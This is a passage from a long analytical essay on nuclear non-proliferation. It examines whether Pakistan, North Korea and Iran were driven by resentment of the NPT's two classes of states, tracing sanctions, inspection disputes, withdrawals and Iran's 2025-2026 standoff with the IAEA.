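Pakistan's strongest complaints concerned selective enforcement. Washington stopped development aid in September 1977 over the French plant, agreed to resume it a year later, and cut it off again in April 1979 under the Symington Amendment, an American law against aid to countries that import enrichment technology without safeguards. Shahi had told the Americans in 1978 that Pakistan had "the unfettered right to do what it wishes". Carter's envoy on proliferation, Gerard Smith, admitted that the United States could be accused of having tolerated Israel's bomb. Unlike Shahi, he concluded that another exception would ruin what consistency American policy had left.

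After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan as a supply route to the Afghan resistance and became much more tolerant of its nuclear work. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes senior officials obscuring that work to protect Pakistan's aid. After Soviet troops left, President George H. W. Bush refused to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the aid stopped in 1990. It looked to Pakistanis, with some reason, as though the United States applied the rules only when it didn't need Pakistan. These reversals allow a rough test of whether the sanctions drove the programme. It continued through the sanctions of 1979 and, by Hossain's account, gained momentum after American policy softened in 1981. He thinks the 1990 cut-off had little effect.

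Religion added to the grievance. In 1978 Zia told a Saudi newspaper that a Pakistani bomb "would reinforce the power of the Muslim world", a remark that Hummel considered a gaffe. Western writers began calling it the "Islamic bomb", though nobody spoke of a Christian or Hindu bomb. Many Pakistanis concluded that the West opposed their programme because they were Muslims. According to Feroz Khan, this belief is now central to the country's nuclear thinking, along with the belief that only the bomb can guarantee Pakistan's survival. He adds that both beliefs were largely absent when Bhutto took power in 1971, so resentment at being singled out cannot explain the decision at Multan.

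Outside opposition may have made Pakistan's nuclear programme harder to give up. Feroz Khan writes that the more India and the West opposed it, "the more precious it became", until it was a symbol of national determination. The army gave him generous access, and Business Standard accuses him of repeating the army's view of events, so he may overstate that determination. If he is right, his account is close to the middle version of the claim, except that Pakistanis resented being treated worse than India and Israel, which were also outside the treaty. Equal rules for all the treaty's members would not have removed that resentment.

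India's 2008 waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the comparison more painful for Pakistan. By 2016 India was seeking full membership of the group, and Pakistan wanted to join too. In *South Asia's Nuclear Apartheid*, the Pakistani analyst Adnan Qaiser called the preference for India "nuclear apartheid", turning India's own old phrase against it. He counts at least twelve countries that objected to admitting India because it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan opposed the treaty but benefited from other states' insistence on it. In 2016 Pakistan also offered India a mutual ban on nuclear tests, and its spokesman said that this would send the suppliers a positive signal, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan offers India bilateral arrangement on non-testing of nuclear weapons*. *No First Use Over Non-Testing*, an analysis in South Asian Voices, suggests that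 Pakistan also wanted to embarrass India.

Pakistan's arsenal has grown well beyond earlier forecasts. In 1999 American military intelligence projected 60 to 80 warheads by 2020, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) estimates about 170. Feroz Khan notes that Pakistan rapidly developed short-range nuclear weapons, cruise missiles and weapons for use at sea after 2008. The timing fits both anger at the waiver and worry that imported uranium would free India's own for bombs. But Pakistan had other reasons to expand. Indian planners had been preparing for quick, limited attacks that would stay below the level of nuclear war, and short-range weapons are meant to deter such attacks. *Nuclear Emulation* (Dalton and Tasleem, 2019) traces Pakistan's policy to NATO's 1960s plans for answering attacks of different sizes. The waiver probably added to the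 expansion, but nobody has shown by how much.

Its effect on diplomacy is easier to see. Pakistan has blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, arguing that the treaty must also cover existing stocks, in which India has the advantage. Pakistan's terms for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also become less clear. Qaiser still wrote in 2016 that Pakistan would sign along with India, but Zafar Khan had already reported that it also wanted to be recognized first as a legitimate nuclear power. Pakistan had made this recognition a condition some forty years after Multan, when it already had the weapons.

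## Why did North Korea join the treaty, threaten to leave in 1993 and leave in 2003?

Unlike Israel, India and Pakistan, North Korea joined the treaty, in December 1985, and so accepted a place in the class of states barred from having nuclear weapons. It gave notice to leave in 1993, left in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. If resentment of the two classes drove it out, its demands and complaints during those years should show some sign of this.

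### Reactors from Moscow

North Korea says it joined the treaty mainly to get power stations. According to an account that its state news agency, KCNA (2003), published just after the withdrawal, the government tried in the 1960s and 1970s to buy light-water reactors, the usual kind for generating electricity, from Canada, Sweden and France. Western controls on exports to communist countries prevented the sales. The Soviet Union was willing to supply nuclear technology if North Korea joined the treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards. North Korea joined, and the Soviet Union agreed to supply three reactors.

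KCNA was defending a decision to leave, so its account needs care. But a government that preached self-reliance had little reason to claim falsely that Moscow had imposed a condition on it. KCNA's other explanation is weaker. It says the treaty appealed to North Korea because the treaty's "basic spirit" forbids nuclear powers to threaten other countries, but the text contains no such promise.

The Soviet project ended after a survey of the site. KCNA claims that this failure led North Korea to develop its own graphite-moderated reactors, which run on natural uranium. That cannot be true of the first one, because construction at Yongbyon began around 1980, some five years before the Soviet agreement. Graphite-moderated reactors are also good at producing plutonium for weapons, so North Korea was already building a possible source of bomb material when it joined the treaty.

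### Six years without inspectors

A new non-nuclear-weapon member has eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years. Before concluding one, it wanted the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea, give a legally binding security guarantee and agree to simultaneous inspections. The treaty attaches no such conditions to safeguards.

North Korea's demand for simultaneous inspections comes closest to a demand for equality, since the inspections would presumably have covered American bases in South Korea. But the demand concerned the military balance in Korea, and the United States could have met it without changing the treaty's two classes of states.

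Washington and Seoul met some of the other demands. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and in December South Korea's president declared that there were none in his country. In January 1992 the two allies called off that year's Team Spirit, a large joint military exercise. North Korea signed the safeguards agreement on 30 January, and inspections began in May.

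A CIA estimate that Farago quotes attributed the signature instead to North Korea's "desperate need for Western economic assistance". Moscow had opened diplomatic relations with South Korea in 1990, and North Korea was losing the trade and aid it had received from the communist bloc. Both explanations could be right, and neither involves the treaty's division of states into two classes.

### The missing plutonium

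North Korea declared its nuclear material on 4 May 1992. IAEA teams made six inspections over the next nine months and found that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. They also asked to see two underground sites they suspected of holding waste from undeclared reprocessing, but North Korea refused. Experts estimated that it had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded special inspections of the two sites. The agency can request these when it finds a state's own information inadequate, and they can include places the state has not declared. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. It also accused the IAEA of spying for Washington, because Hans Blix, the agency's director general, had shown the board American satellite pictures.

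North Korea was still formally at war with the United States, so it had an understandable reason to keep inspectors who used American intelligence away from its bases. But that did not explain the missing plutonium, which the inspectors had discovered by examining North Korea's reprocessing facilities, not photographs.

### One day short of leaving

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. The Independent reported that the government called this self-defence and condemned American "nuclear threats". Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told parliament that North Korea had given two grounds, the Team Spirit military exercise and the demand for special inspections (UK Parliament, *North Korea*).

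Team Spirit had resumed that month after a one-year break, reportedly with some nuclear-capable weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *N. Korea and Non-Proliferation*, an editorial written at the time, called their presence a mistake that gave North Korea's leaders a pretext. But the allies had also held the exercise in the first years of North Korea's membership, and North Korea had not given notice of withdrawal then. The demand to open the two sites by 25 March was new in 1993, so the inspections explain the timing better than the exercise does.

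The notice put North Korea's prospects for economic cooperation and diplomatic relations at risk. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that South Korea, Japan and the United States had all made economic cooperation depend on settling the nuclear question, and that Japan's prime minister warned North Korea not to expect progress towards diplomatic relations. But the notice also brought high-level talks with Washington. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the two governments issued a joint statement in which the United States promised not to use or threaten force, including nuclear weapons, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it "deemed necessary".

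North Korea then claimed a "unique status", neither fully in the treaty nor out of it. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 20 April 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), a memorandum from North Korea's foreign ministry, explained what this meant. Inspectors could check seals and service cameras to confirm that nobody had diverted material since February 1993. In March 1994, however, North Korea stopped them from taking certain samples at its reprocessing plant. The ministry objected that these samples would serve to check whether the original declaration had been correct and complete, which was the matter in dispute. North Korea could therefore use its unique status to show that it was no longer diverting material, while still hiding its earlier activities.

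### The Agreed Framework

In June 1994 North Korea left the IAEA, though not the treaty. That October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, under which it would freeze its graphite reactors and related plants and eventually dismantle them. In return, a US-led international consortium would build two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003, and the United States would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States also promised formal assurances against nuclear attack and steps towards normal relations.

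The hardest question was when full inspections would resume. North Korea's chief negotiator, Kang Sok-ju, told the Americans that his army believed the reactor project "was a trick to reveal military sites", and proposed delaying full inspections until 70 to 80 percent of the reactor components had arrived. Farago notes that Kang used the generals' opposition as a bargaining tool, so Kang may have exaggerated it. The final text required full compliance with safeguards once a "significant portion" of the project was complete, but before the delivery of key nuclear components.

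North Korea had now agreed twice, in 1985 and in 1994, to accept the treaty's duties for states without nuclear weapons in return for power reactors. KCNA later wrote that if the builders had kept to the schedule, North Korea "would have returned to the treaty". This willingness to accept reactors in exchange is strong evidence against exclusion as a motive, because the treaty's two classes would have stayed the same. The evidence is not conclusive, though, since North Korea may never have meant to give up the option of building weapons.

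Both sides failed to keep the bargain. The consortium signed the supply contract almost eight months late, in December 1995, and broke ground only in August 1997. Oil arrived irregularly, and Washington did not announce a broad easing of sanctions until September 1999. North Korea began a secret effort to enrich uranium while its plutonium plants stood idle. According to Farago, it received enrichment equipment from Pakistan around 2000, and the Clinton administration knew about the project but chose not to act.

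In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, confronted the North Koreans in Pyongyang about enrichment. In November the United States decided to stop the oil shipments, and North Korea then restarted its frozen plants and expelled the inspectors. KCNA denied the enrichment accusation and blamed President George W. Bush, who had called the country part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. His hostility may well have hastened the withdrawal, but it cannot explain why North Korea began the enrichment work, because that work started earlier.

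### The withdrawal and the three-month rule

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect immediately. Article X requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that all but one day of that period had already passed in 1993, before it suspended its earlier notice. By that count, it left the treaty on 11 January. Governments that treated the announcement as a new notice expected the withdrawal to take effect on 10 April.

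The treaty has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal, so it is unclear whether the notice period pauses or starts again. Under North Korea's reading, a state that had suspended one notice could later leave overnight, which would suit any state that wanted to threaten withdrawal repeatedly. China and Russia blocked American-led efforts to agree a Security Council statement, the Acronym Institute reported, and North Korea's exact status remained unclear after 10 April. The choice between the two dates has mattered little since then, because both have passed. Anyone who still regards North Korea as a member has to argue that the notice itself was invalid, for example because a state should not be able to escape a breach by leaving. The question may matter again if Iran's parliament passes its withdrawal bills.

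### What North Korea complained about

In KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), North Korea complained mainly about the United States. It said Washington had listed it as a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack, stopped the oil shipments and refused a non-aggression treaty. It called the IAEA "a servant and a spokesman for the US" and objected to two resolutions the agency had adopted against it. It did not complain that five other states could keep nuclear weapons. The table sorts North Korea's grievances at three moments.

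| Complaint | Notice, March 1993 | Memorandum, April 1994 | Withdrawal, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American threats | Team Spirit | Plans to resume Team Spirit | "Axis of evil"; fear of nuclear attack |
| IAEA partiality | Demand for special inspections | Reliance on American intelligence; leniency towards America's friends | Two resolutions; silence about American violations |
| The treaty's two classes | Not among the grounds Hogg listed | One remark quoted from a Thai newspaper | None |

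The 1994 memorandum has a section on "double standards", but most of it concerns how the IAEA and the Security Council applied the rules. The foreign ministry claimed that the agency had carried out more than 100 inspections in other countries without making an issue of their weapons work, then condemned North Korea after six. The Thai article that the ministry quoted mentioned North Korea's displeasure at the treaty's "discriminatory nature", but it compared North Korea with countries that had admitted making bombs. It presumably meant South Africa, whose president had made such an admission a few weeks before the article appeared. Like Pakistan, North Korea mostly resented Washington's leniency towards countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers.

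North Korea's silence about the five nuclear-weapon states is weak evidence, as Israel's was, because it had not yet admitted having weapons and still claimed in its January 2003 statement to have "no intention to produce nuclear weapons". Its demands in the negotiations are stronger evidence. Kang bargained over reactors, assurances and the date of inspections, and North Korea's main demand in January 2003 was a non-aggression treaty. Washington could have granted all of these while North Korea remained a non-nuclear-weapon state.

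### Deterrence, aid or survival?

North Korea had long feared the United States. American officials made nuclear threats during the Korean War of 1950–53, and the United States later stationed nuclear weapons in South Korea. Farago traces North Korea's nuclear programme to these events. North Korea also came to doubt its allies. In the mid-1980s Kim Jong Il, the future leader, wrote that it was "impossible to depend on others for the defence of one's own country". Its allies then recognised South Korea, the Soviet Union in 1990 and China in 1992. In March 2003, soon after American forces invaded Iraq, North Korea's ruling party declared that the country had left the treaty to avoid "the miserable fate of Iraq".

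This explanation fits poorly with the events of 1992, when North Korea gave a false account of its plutonium even though the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea and suspended the Team Spirit military exercise. A defender of the deterrence theory can answer that American missiles and bombers could still reach North Korea from elsewhere, and that Washington could reverse its concessions within days, as it partly did when it resumed the exercise.

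Bargaining for aid explains much of what North Korea did in the 1990s. The country suspended its withdrawal after getting talks, and froze its reactors in exchange for oil and new reactors. But bargaining does not explain the secret enrichment work, because a government cannot trade a programme that nobody knows about. It also does not explain what North Korea did later. The country tested a bomb in October 2006 and five more by 2017, despite UN sanctions, and Farago estimates that it now has about 45 weapons.

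The third explanation is that the Kims wanted to stay in power. The same CIA estimate suggested that Kim Jong Il resisted full inspections partly to reassure the old guard that he could be trusted with the country, at a time when the economy was failing and there were rumours of opposition in the army. Regime survival could explain why he wanted both foreign help and a bomb, but, like Farago's broad notion of security, it could explain almost any decision.

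Fear of the United States was probably the main reason for the weapons programme, and the need for aid explains why North Korea was willing to slow it down for a few years. The guarantee test is hard to apply here because North Korea wanted a promise from the country it feared, whereas Pakistan wanted American protection against India. North Korea received such promises in 1991 and 1993 but kept the option of building a bomb, which may show that it never intended to disarm, or just that it did not believe the promises.

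### Joining, then cheating

North Korea never got the Soviet reactors, but membership had other uses. It entitled the country to America's general promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, which an American official confirmed in January 1991 applied to North Korea. More importantly, North Korea could bargain by threatening to leave, which India and Pakistan could not do because they had never joined. But membership also brought in the inspectors who caught it cheating.

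A state can join the treaty and later resent its lower status, so North Korea's membership does not by itself rule out that resentment as a motive for seeking the bomb. The two-tier structure did play some part in the 1993 crisis, because only non-nuclear-weapon states must accept comprehensive inspections. But if the treaty had banned nuclear weapons for every state, including the United States, North Korea would still have had undeclared plutonium to hide, and inspectors would still have looked for it.

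North Korea's case gives a little support to the middle version of the claim. North Korea said in 2003 that staying in the treaty would allow others to infringe "the dignity of our nation", and anger at selective treatment may have made it less willing to compromise. But the partiality it described came from the United States and the IAEA. The same American influence and the same quarrel could have arisen under a treaty with one class of members.

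### Asking for recognition

North Korea now emphasizes its nuclear status. NK News reported that during a preparatory meeting in Vienna for the treaty's 2026 review conference, North Korea's mission there answered its critics with a statement calling the country a "responsible nuclear weapons state". In May 2026, during the conference, North Korea's UN envoy said in a statement carried by KCNA that the constitution enshrined this status, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. He also complained that the conference had abandoned disarmament and become "a place of malicious accusation" against sovereign states (Gokmen, 2026, *North Korea says it's not bound to any treaty on non-proliferation*). That September a vice foreign minister told the General Assembly that the status was permanently fixed "both physically and legally",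 repeating North Korea's 2025 position (The Korea Times, 2026, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*).

Kim Jong Un, Kim Jong Il's son and successor, also wants Washington to accept this status. The South Korean journalist Kim (2026) reports in *트럼프, 김정은에 만나자 요청했지만⋯北 조건 내걸어 무산* that Kim Jong Un demands official recognition as a nuclear power. In February 2026 he said that the two countries could coexist peacefully if the United States accepted his nuclear programme, and would otherwise face "eternal confrontation". The treaty's 1967 cut-off rules out formal nuclear-weapon status for North Korea, but Washington could stop demanding disarmament, as it has in practice with Israel, India and Pakistan. In *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*, Feng (2026) calls North Korea the only de facto nuclear state that America refuses to accommodate.

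Recognition as a nuclear-weapon state looks like an aim North Korea adopted later, not its reason for starting the programme. In January 2003 it was still offering to prove to Washington that it was making no nuclear weapons, which a government seeking that recognition would not have done. Recognition became useful once North Korea had an arsenal, because acceptance would weaken the case for sanctions and make the weapons harder to bargain away. It may also have become a matter of pride, which could make the arsenal more permanent.

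An attempt to arrange a summit in November 2026 might have shown how much official nuclear status matters to North Korea. American officials considered declaring the Korean War over, opening liaison offices and issuing a statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear state nor demand that it dismantle its weapons. North Korea set conditions that Washington could not accept, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip*, though an American official denied any push for a summit. Nobody has published the conditions. If North Korea insisted on the word "recognise", the status now matters to it a good deal. But *DPRK Throws Cold Water on Trump's Summit Hopes* (Park, 2026) reports that Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said that month that an end to America's "hostile policy" was the key to solving all problems.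 The conditions may equally have concerned sanctions and military exercises, which North Korea was already complaining about in the 1990s.

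## What do Iran's appeals to treaty rights and fairness show?

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 and, unlike North Korea, has never left it. Nobody has shown that it has built a bomb. It has hedged by acquiring much of what a bomb requires, while its officials cited the treaty in their own defence. If exclusion were the motive, those officials should be angry that five states may keep weapons that Iran may not have. They sometimes say this, but for most of the past twenty years they have demanded the full rights of a non-nuclear-weapon state. Since June 2025 they have complained mainly that the treaty did not stop anyone from bombing their country.

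### The argument over Article IV

Iran's legal case rests on Article IV, which promises peaceful nuclear energy to every party to the treaty. Iranian officials argue that it covers enriching uranium, because producing energy requires fuel. They can point to Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil, all non-nuclear-weapon states that enrich uranium without anyone accusing them of a breach. In 2010 the treaty's review conference also agreed that members should respect each other's choices about nuclear fuel.

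American officials reply that the article does not mention enrichment and so creates no right to it. They also stress that it requires peaceful activities to conform with the treaty's bans on transferring and acquiring weapons. A state that hides nuclear work from inspectors gives others reason to doubt that the work is peaceful. In 2006 the Security Council issued a binding order for Iran to suspend enrichment, and a member's duties under the UN Charter override its duties under other treaties. Iran rejected the order, saying that nobody had proved it was making a weapon.

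Iran probably has the better argument on the general question of whether the treaty protects a right to enrich uranium. Article IV does not mention enrichment, but it does not mention reactors either, so the omission proves little. Iran's own claim to the right is weaker, because the right depends on compliance and Iran has repeatedly hidden nuclear work from inspectors.

Whichever side is right, Iran is asking for equality with other non-nuclear-weapon states, such as Japan, not for the status of a nuclear-weapon state, such as China. The five nuclear-weapon states could meet that demand without giving up any warheads or admitting a sixth state to their group.

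### Secret work and the 2015 deal

Iran concealed its enrichment work for about eighteen years, until an exiled opposition group exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device. Some activities continued afterwards, but the agency found no credible sign of any after 2009. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. Iran has always denied that it sought a bomb.

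The enrichment work began in the mid-1980s, about fifteen years after Iran joined the treaty and during a war in which Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iranian troops. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament during that war and later president, told an Iranian magazine in 2015 that officials had wanted a nuclear option in case an enemy used nuclear weapons against them. He said this thirty years later, but it undercut the official denials, which makes it more credible than most speeches. He attributed the officials' interest to fear of an attack, not to the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states.

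In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five nuclear-weapon states and Germany. Iran accepted limits that the treaty does not impose on any state. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return it got relief from sanctions. The other parties also promised that once Iran had carried out the agreement, they would treat its programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

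That promise matters for the price test, which is whether a state will trade its objection away. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief and, eventually, the same treatment as any other non-nuclear-weapon state. A government that found that status intolerable would be unlikely to have bargained for it. But Iran also kept centrifuges, so the deal would have suited a government that planned to wait and build a weapon later.

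President Trump left the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran waited about a year before exceeding them. By June 2025 it had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, by the IAEA's estimate, and a bomb needs about 90 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Jewish Press' editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that this far exceeds any plausible civilian need. It does, but Iran might have wanted the stockpile as a step towards a bomb or as something to trade for the end of sanctions, and we can't tell which from the uranium alone.

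### The attacks and the dispute over inspections

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Since 2019 Iran had failed to cooperate fully with questions about nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that uranium traces found at such sites are further evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, as Daily Sabah's *Nuclear watchdog refers Iran to UNSC for first time in 2 decades* reports.

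Also on 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

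The IAEA then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, according to the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium.

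A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (Asharq Al-Awsat, 18 November 2026). American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again. In March a group of lawmakers introduced an urgent bill to leave the treaty. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that the bill would also repeal the law that put the 2015 agreement into effect and endorse peaceful nuclear projects with friendly countries. Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for parliament's security committee, supported withdrawal but said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed.

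On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, so Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility".

Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, said that the American and Israeli attacks had caused what the board called non-compliance (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). This is at best half right, because although the attacks help explain why inspectors cannot visit the bombed sites, the board had already found Iran in breach the day before the bombing started.

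Lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board later that month, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

### Where things stood in early December 2026

Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites since June 2025. In the three months before the board's November 2026 meeting, they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, for a few days in September. The IAEA said in its November report that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The agency does not know whether material was diverted, which is not evidence that Iran is making a bomb. Grossi had said in October that nothing suggested Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants,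 though a hidden plant could escape his notice.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board on 19 November that Iran was "stonewalling" and that no technical reason prevented inspections (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iranian officials have named several conditions for letting inspectors back in. Iran told the IAEA that the American military threat must end first (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). A deputy foreign minister demanded a permanent end to the war and other concessions. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA must condemn the attacks, and he called the suspension a wartime security measure (Savage Minds, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*).

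Calls to leave the treaty have also spread beyond parliament. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints and oversees the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity". The National Security Council would make the decision and the supreme leader would have the final say (Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty*, 2026). On 23 November the chairman of parliament's security committee said lawmakers could pass a law quickly once the leadership decided, but Baghaei said it had not yet done so (Vestnik Kavkaza, November 2026). An Iranian lawmaker said China and Russia have advised Iran not to build nuclear weapons (Daily Pakistan, *China, Russia advise Iran Not to Build Nuclear Weapons*).

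At the start of December, nothing had been settled and Iran was still a party to the treaty. Trump said on 1 December that he no longer wanted an agreement with Iran and that the American naval blockade would continue, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*.

### What Iranian officials complain about

Iran has made three kinds of complaint, and only one is about the treaty's two classes.

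| Complaint | Examples from 2026 | Would a treaty with one class of members remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty's two classes | Officials point out that nuclear-armed states attacked a state without nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Selective enforcement | Washington shielded Israel at the IAEA; Grossi passes information to Israel | No, because Israel is not a member |
| Failure to protect inspected sites | Membership did not prevent the attacks, and the IAEA has not condemned the attackers | No, because the attackers used conventional weapons |

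At the May 2010 review conference in New York, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad attacked the treaty's inequality, denouncing the nuclear powers for keeping their arsenals. That argument has almost disappeared from the present debate about leaving the treaty. Iranian diplomats came closest to it at the 2026 review conference, which failed partly over Iran. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), they and others emphasised that two nuclear-armed states had bombed a non-nuclear-weapon state's inspected facilities. But they objected to the bombing itself, and wanted the conference to condemn it.

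Complaints about selective enforcement are more common. In June 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna accused Washington of having threatened the IAEA's budget to stop the agency from fully suspending Israel, which had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Abolfazl Zohrevand, a member of Iran's parliament, accused Grossi of giving documents to Israel, which is not a party to the treaty (Minval Politika, November 2026). India is an even better comparison for Iran, because it got its 2008 waiver while Iran, a treaty member, was under UN sanctions for enriching uranium.

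Some lawmakers, including the former foreign minister Manouchehr Mottaki, say Iran never received the civilian technology the treaty promised (Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*). That is an exaggeration, since Russia built and fuels the power station at Bushehr. Their complaint is again about a benefit the treaty is supposed to give non-nuclear-weapon states.

The main argument for leaving the treaty is that it failed to protect inspected sites. Ebrahim Rezaei wrote in March that the treaty "has brought us no benefit" and had not protected Iran from attacks by nuclear powers. Zohrevand told the Russian news agency TASS that the strikes and the killing of nuclear scientists had "pushed" Iran out of the treaty (*Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*). The Assembly of Experts gave repeated threats as its reason.

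The treaty does not promise to protect members from attack, so Iran cannot claim that anyone broke such a promise. Grossi told the board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and the IAEA's own statute, but this was not the condemnation Iran wants. The Jewish Press adds that no clause lets a member suspend inspections until the agency makes a political statement, and argues that openness is "the surest protection against attack". The legal point is sound, but the practical advice is harder to accept because inspectors were still working in Iran when Israel started bombing. Other governments may conclude that inspections would not protect them either.

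The attacks would give Iran a stronger legal case for withdrawal than North Korea had. The bombing of inspected nuclear plants surely counts among the "extraordinary events" that Article X requires. Critics would answer that Iran was already in breach and should not escape an investigation by leaving.

### Sacred values and public opinion

Ordinary Iranians might resent the treaty's classes even if their leaders do not. Two experiments by Morteza Dehghani, Scott Atran and colleagues offer some evidence about what the nuclear programme meant to Iranians before the wars. The researchers wanted to know whether something so new could become a "sacred value", which people refuse to trade for material gain. Psychologists had mostly studied such values in old religious or territorial disputes.

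*Emerging Sacred Values* (2009) asked Iranians to judge hypothetical deals to end the nuclear programme, some of which included money. Respondents who treated the programme as sacred disapproved more strongly of the deals that included money. *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (2010) reported a further experiment by the same team, run within a survey of Iranians, that tested penalties such as economic sanctions as well as rewards. A fairly small minority held nuclear energy sacred, and among them both rewards and penalties backfired, increasing anger and opposition to a deal. The experiment found this pattern for nuclear energy but not for nuclear weapons.

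That last result counts against an exclusion motive, at least among the public. The treaty promises nuclear energy to everyone but reserves weapons for five states. If Iranians were angry at being shut out of the privileged class, they should have reacted at least as strongly about weapons as about energy. The participants seem closer to Hymans's "sportsmanlike nationalists", who are proud of their country's technology without wanting a bomb. Still, some may have thought it unwise to admit wanting weapons that their government and the supreme leader had condemned.

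The experiments also make the price test harder to interpret. Someone who refuses money to give up the nuclear programme may regard it as a national right, so a refusal doesn't necessarily show resentment of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Iran's leaders did accept a deal in 2015, but it let them keep enriching uranium. In November 2026 the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, still called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line".

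Iranian opinion about nuclear weapons has probably changed since 2010. In 2024 the political scientist Peyman Asadzade reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that roughly seven in ten Iranians surveyed would support having them. The survey preceded the attacks of June 2025, so the attacks cannot explain the result, though they may have raised support further. People who want the bomb do not necessarily want to leave the treaty. Zohrevand claims that the public "fully supports" withdrawal, and another lawmaker calls it a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)), but politicians' wartime claims are weaker evidence of public opinion than a poll.

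### What a hedging state can tell us

Hedging makes motives hard to identify. A government would enrich uranium and insist that its purposes were peaceful whether it wanted a bomb for protection, a bomb for status or only a bargaining chip. Iran also has the same reason as Israel and North Korea not to say that it wants what the five recognised nuclear states have, since that would come close to admitting a weapons programme. Historians do not have the private records of Iran's leaders that could settle the matter.

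The two classes have not changed since 1970, so they cannot by themselves explain why Iranian calls to leave the treaty grew so much after June 2025. Earlier threats also followed pressure on Iran. In January 2020 the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran would leave if European governments took the nuclear dispute to the Security Council. The IAEA's board has since reported Iran to the Council, and Iran has not left, which suggests that its threats are partly a bargaining tool.

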